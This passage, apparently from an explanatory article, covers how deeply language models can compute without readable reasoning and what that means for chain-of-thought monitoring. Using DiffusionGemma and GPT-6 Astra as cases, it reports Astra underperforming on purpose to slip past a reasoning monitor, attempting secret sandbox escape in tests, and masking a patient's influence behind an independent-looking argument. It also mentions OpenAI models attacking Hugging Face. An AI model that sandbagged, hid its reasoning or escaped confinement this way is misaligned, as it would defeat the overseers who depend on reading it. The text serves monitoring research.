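with each logarithm rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and about a million tokens of input. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width raises this by less than 5%, to 5,580, while running all the layers twice raises it to 10,680.

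This is why NLS depth has grown slowly in open models even as they have become much larger. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it between model size and data in the usual way, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. One extra loop through the whole stack would double it at once. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

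Two recent Chinese models are well above the usual depth for their number of layers. In Kimi-K3, the extra depth comes from a kind of attention that carries a running state from token to token, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it comes mostly from a routine that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. The routine runs twice in each of 61 layers and takes about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200. It has no learned parameters, so it can't contain hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition of depth. A high depth is therefore a reason to check where the steps are, but isn't evidence of danger by itself.

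### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

The definition of "readable" can change the result far more than the counting method does. DiffusionGemma, a text model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B, fills a block of text with random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another.

Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the embeddings of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the visible text can show only one of the words, but the average includes both. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between steps.

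| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure applies if the model runs all 48 steps. In practice, it stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the figure to about a third. That is still nearly ten times Gemma 4's figure.

To find out which assumption was better, Engels and colleagues restricted the information in the vectors. They kept the probabilities of only the eight likeliest tokens at each position, or only of tokens with a probability above 3%, and flattened the rest. Under either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then looked at the tokens they had kept in responses to 800 user prompts. The likelier ones mostly matched or resembled the final token at that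 position or a nearby one, so the vectors seemed to carry the model's guesses about its text. The sets of eight also contained many tokens that they couldn't interpret, probably because one token often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the steps are largely readable and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. Its vectors blend tokens in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary text, and they expect this kind of interpretation to get harder as models grow.

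The two groups mostly answer different questions. The restriction test shows that this version of the model can do these tasks without the hidden information that was removed. NLS depth describes what the design would allow after different training, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make similar models much more opaque. Their test also kept the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, and eight tokens with precise weights can carry more information than eight words. The 1.1 figure seems closer to the truth for deciding whether to trust the current DiffusionGemma, but a developer planning a more heavily trained successor should take 28.6 seriously.

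### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the NLS depth paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

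*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

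Jakub Pachocki replied on the social network X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture, and he promised to explain those reasons later. He did not say whether Astra has loops.

If the statement is correct, Astra can't be doing thousands of passes' worth of unread reasoning, but its depth could still have increased substantially. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would take several years of ordinary scaling.

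OpenAI released the model two days after the news report, along with its own measurements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability fell substantially compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and checked it for signs of behavior such as cheating on a coding task. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others.

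Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release and found that, in a single forward pass, it could solve about half of the competition math problems that take people 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Still, Astra is at most two or three times as deep, so depth alone is hard to credit for an increase of more than eightfold, unless small increases in depth have very large effects. Better training probably contributed too.

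OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. When asked to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI does not make the same claim about Astra's shorter reasoning or its greater ability without reasoning. It does report that ability without reasoning and control over the chain of thought rose together.

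Raschka argues that looping may not be the cause of the decline. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, but few people would call Sol much harder to interpret because it writes less. A looped model still writes ordinary text, and extra computation before each token doesn't make that text false.

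This is a good argument against treating short reasoning as proof of loops. It offers less reassurance, because shorter text gives a monitor less evidence, whatever the cause. Some evidence also suggests that loops themselves shorten reasoning. With the same weights, Koi-4B wrote a third less with four loops than with one. Raschka cites a contrary case, a small model that fed its final state into the next token's computation. Its reasoning became shorter at first, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

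Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. This seems right. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by training a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data and giving both the same monitoring tests. If Astra does have loops, running it with fewer of them would take less compute but would be a less reliable test.

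*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If models without loops show the same decline, looping can't fully explain it.

### Is measured idleness reassuring?

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on what a model could compute unread, while removal tests, decoding and early exit show how much of that depth the model uses on the inputs tested. In the 12-step plan example, a model with three loops could do at most 12 steps unread. If it does only 4 per pass, it still has to write down two intermediate results, so a monitor has not yet lost any information.

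Evidence from open models gives some support to this more comfortable view, since several looped models determine most answer tokens in their first loop and Huginn's loops can't replace written reasoning. An overseer who judged only by depth would greatly overestimate how much unread reasoning these models do.

Average depth use over ordinary text is the wrong measure for rare, harmful behavior, because a plan to deceive a monitor might depend on only a few difficult tokens on which the model uses every loop.

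Further training is a bigger problem, because it can make a model use its idle depth without any change in the architecture, as it did in the small models fine-tuned on family stories. Developers can also train a model to do several written steps within one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves NLS depth unchanged, because the network is as deep as before. In the 12-step example, the model would use all 12 steps per pass and no longer write down either result, but the reported ceiling would stay the same.

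A capable model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model chose on its own to do badly on a test of its unread reasoning, its loops would look idle.

Finding that a model doesn't use its extra depth is reassuring only for the version and kind of task tested, so developers need to repeat the measurement after every major round of training. A low limit on depth gives longer-lasting reassurance, because training can't lengthen the longest path through a fixed network. But a low limit doesn't make the model's written text honest or clear, and even an ordinary model can do some harmful tasks in one forward pass.

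One way to estimate the gap between the depth a model could use and the depth it does use is to fine-tune a copy to solve problems with a known number of dependent steps and no written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues point out that heavy fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, so it is a poor measure of current ability. That is an advantage here because the overseer wants to know what more training could do. If the copy still fails on problems with more than four steps, the spare depth is probably hard to use. If it soon manages 12 steps, the original model's idle loops offer little protection.

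### What performative reasoning does to a monitor

Reasoning text can also stop reflecting the computation behind an answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often settled on an answer early on recall questions and kept writing. A monitor that waits for the text to reach a conclusion detects such a decision late. If the monitor is meant to block actions before they happen, the delay may matter more than the wasted tokens.

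The chain of thought may also contain a reason that wasn't the real one. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. This shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent medical argument, so the monitor had trouble detecting the opinion's influence, even when the reasoning was longer.

Yet idle text, which doesn't contribute to the answer, can still be useful for oversight. OpenAI found that monitoring generally improves as chains of thought get longer. In a test that asked models to secretly break out of a restricted environment, Astra evaded the reasoning monitor less often when it was allowed to reason more, apparently because it sometimes mentioned its real aim. Developers can't tell from accuracy how many such admissions are lost when idle text is cut, so those who trim reasoning to save money should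 retest the monitor as well as the model.

Monitoring is most reliable when a task really needs written steps. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a math problem secretly while doing a programming job, and chose problems that take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. The monitor also caught every successful attack on OpenAI's decoy server, including some in which Astra had written no reasoning. Monitoring actions helps less when a model deliberately underperforms, because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake.

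These results limit how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down, but that limit changes with the model. A task that needs thousands of written tokens today may fit into one forward pass after more training or with more loops, and a monitor would then see only the model's actions.

### What developers could report

No single number covers both what a model could do unread and what it does, so developers would need to publish several:

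| Measurement | Available | What it shows | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLS depth, as a multiple of a public model's | before training | the longest unread chain | ignores whether the model uses it |
| Score without written reasoning, at each loop count | after training | how hard a task the model can do unread | the model may underperform |
| The same score after fine-tuning on serial problems | after training | how much spare depth training could fill | may overstate current ability |
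| Share of loops and text that removal tests find idle | after training | how much the output depends on them | applies only to the inputs tested |
| Monitor's success at matched reasoning lengths, and share of near-empty chains | after training | whether the text contains the evidence a monitor needs | depends on the scenarios |

Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure for models with a variable number of loops, but they would also like to see how depth varies across requests. An average of two loops would hide a setting that runs 32 loops on the hardest tasks. Developers should also disclose whether they trained a model on a deeper model's outputs, since a shallow model could learn habits that it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

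Depth also leaves out communication between models. If many agents exchange internal states instead of text, the longest chain may barely change while the total amount of unread computation grows greatly. Sheffield and colleagues propose measuring this separately, as the largest number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Most of these figures would reveal little about how a company builds its models. Pachocki has already given a rough depth for Astra. A more precise figure, with the counting method and a public model for comparison, would let outsiders check how much of the increase is new. If Astra has loops, its scores at different loop counts would show how much the loops contribute to its unread reasoning.
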